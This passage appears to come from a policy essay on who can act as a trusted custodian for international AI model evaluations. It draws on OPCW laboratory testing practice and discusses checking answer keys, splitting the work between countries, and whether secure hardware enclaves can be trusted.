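A single custodian has no other test to compare its own with, but it can look for suspicious patterns in the results. In the 58th OPCW test, nine of the 25 laboratories supplied insufficient data for the same chemical, which suggests that the chemical was unusually difficult or that the rules for it were unclear. Similarly, if every leading model gives the same "wrong" answer to one of the 300 questions, the custodian should ask an outside expert to check the answer key. This method won't find mistakes that the models and the question writers share.

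Foreign governments may also suspect even a competent custodian of favouring its own country's companies. NIST says AITE is open to anyone who accepts its rules, but developers may still refuse to send unreleased models to a rival government. The custodian could divide the work as the OPCW does, with one country preparing the questions and another marking the answers. Neither could then easily change the result alone, but more people would see the questions.

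An enclave could give each country a veto, because the test wouldn't start until all of them had approved the code. The countries would still have to trust the hardware. The pilot used chips from Intel and Nvidia, and AMD is the other main supplier that Trask and colleagues discuss. All three companies are American, so a government that doubted an American custodian might also doubt the enclave.
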